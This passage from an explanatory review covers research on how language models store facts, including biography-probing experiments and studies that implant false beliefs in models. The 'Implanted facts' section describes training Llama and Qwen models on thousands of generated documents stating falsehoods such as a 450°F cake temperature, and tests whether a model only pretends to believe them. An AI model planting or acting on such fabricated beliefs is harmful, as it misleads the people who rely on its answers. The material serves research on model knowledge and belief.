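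Allen-Zhu and Li trained a small model, with 124 million parameters, only on these biographies. They then trained it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" Finally, they tested it on the same kinds of questions about the other half. Its training had included those people's biographies but no questions about them.

| Biographies in the training text | Correct answers about the other half |
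|---|---|
| One per person, facts always in the same order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings per person, same order | 41% |
| One wording per person, in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings per person, in shuffled order | 96.6% |

With one biography per person, the model memorized the text almost perfectly. When it continued a biography, it predicted the first token of each fact correctly more than 99% of the time. But it could rarely answer questions about the same facts. Its best result was 33%, for birth dates, which always came straight after the name, and it averaged about 5% on the other five facts. A model more than five times as large, which had read every biography 1,350 times, also failed at the questions.

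Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe could predict a person's employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name. The model had apparently stored something like "the person born on this date, who studied this subject at this university, works here", so a question that gave only the name did not supply enough of the original text to bring out the answer. In the model trained on five shuffled wordings, the probe was almost always right before the biography stated any facts, because that model had linked the employer directly to the name.

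The first of these models fits the reproduction view very well, and the second fits the view that a model stores a fact once. Both had the same design and were trained on text about the same people, but the text itself differed. Each view may therefore be right about different facts within one model. A model may represent a fact independently of its wording if the training text stated it in many ways, but be able to retrieve it only through a stock sentence if the fact always appeared in that sentence.

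When some people, like celebrities, had several varied biographies each in the training text, the model also answered better about people who had only one. The extra text about celebrities contained nothing about where anyone else worked, so the model had evidently learned to link facts to names in general.

Including questions in the original training text also raised accuracy. A model trained on the biographies together with questions about half of the people answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half correctly, even with one biography per person. *Physics of Language Models* (2023), the second part of the same project, confirms that varied wording matters less with this kind of training. Real training data contains many questions and answers, so large models probably depend less on varied wording than the model that scored 9.7%.

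Another limit of the experiment is that the models were small, though *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which uses similar biographies, cites evidence that small models trained on such biographies store and use facts much as large ones do. A more important limit is that Allen-Zhu and Li used only one wording for each type of question. They showed that varied training text helps a model answer questions about facts it learned from biographies, but not that it makes the model's answers agree when a question is reworded. Asking each question in several new ways would test this directly.

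### Implanted facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how far a model applies a fact learned from varied text beyond answering direct questions. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to accept 24 false facts, one at a time, including that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, another language model wrote about 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbook passages, that treated it as true. The researchers mixed these documents with the same number of ordinary web pages so that the model would not bring up the fact everywhere.

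They then gave the model tasks that depended on the implanted fact but didn't ask about it. For the cake example, these included writing code for a smart oven and estimating how much bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. The model usually answered in line with the implanted fact, except when the fact was blatantly false.

Slocum and colleagues also tested the effect of variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how much they differed. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of a single description. Variety made little difference to how well models answered direct questions, but models trained on more varied documents did much better on the indirect tasks. Models trained only on paraphrases could state a fact but often failed to apply it. Training on a narrow range of text is therefore one way to produce the partial models that the fourth view describes.

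It is hard to explain as copying how the model used the fact in indirect tasks, but the model might have been pretending to believe it. Slocum and colleagues checked this by telling the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. This hardly changed its answers about most of the facts. When they told an ordinary model to pretend that a fact was true, it did so at first but often stopped when asked to examine its own reasoning.

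Blatantly false facts were less stable. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text that stated it. The new documents contradicted what the model had read about gravity in pretraining, and the prompt affected which it followed. Conflicting training text may cause similar contradictions outside such experiments.

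In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained to find any difference between the model's internal representations of implanted falsehoods and true statements identified most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues caution that this doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieved those it represented differently, because the probes may have picked up quirks of the artificial documents.

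Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B to treat any fact placed in a marked part of the prompt as its own knowledge. They used documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact stated before each document. They then tested the model on facts not used in training and counted the replies that acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the share of such replies rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

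The test facts did not appear in the training documents, so the model had learned a general way of using information from the prompt. But when users questioned its answers, it abandoned the facts more often than models trained on thousands of documents about each fact.
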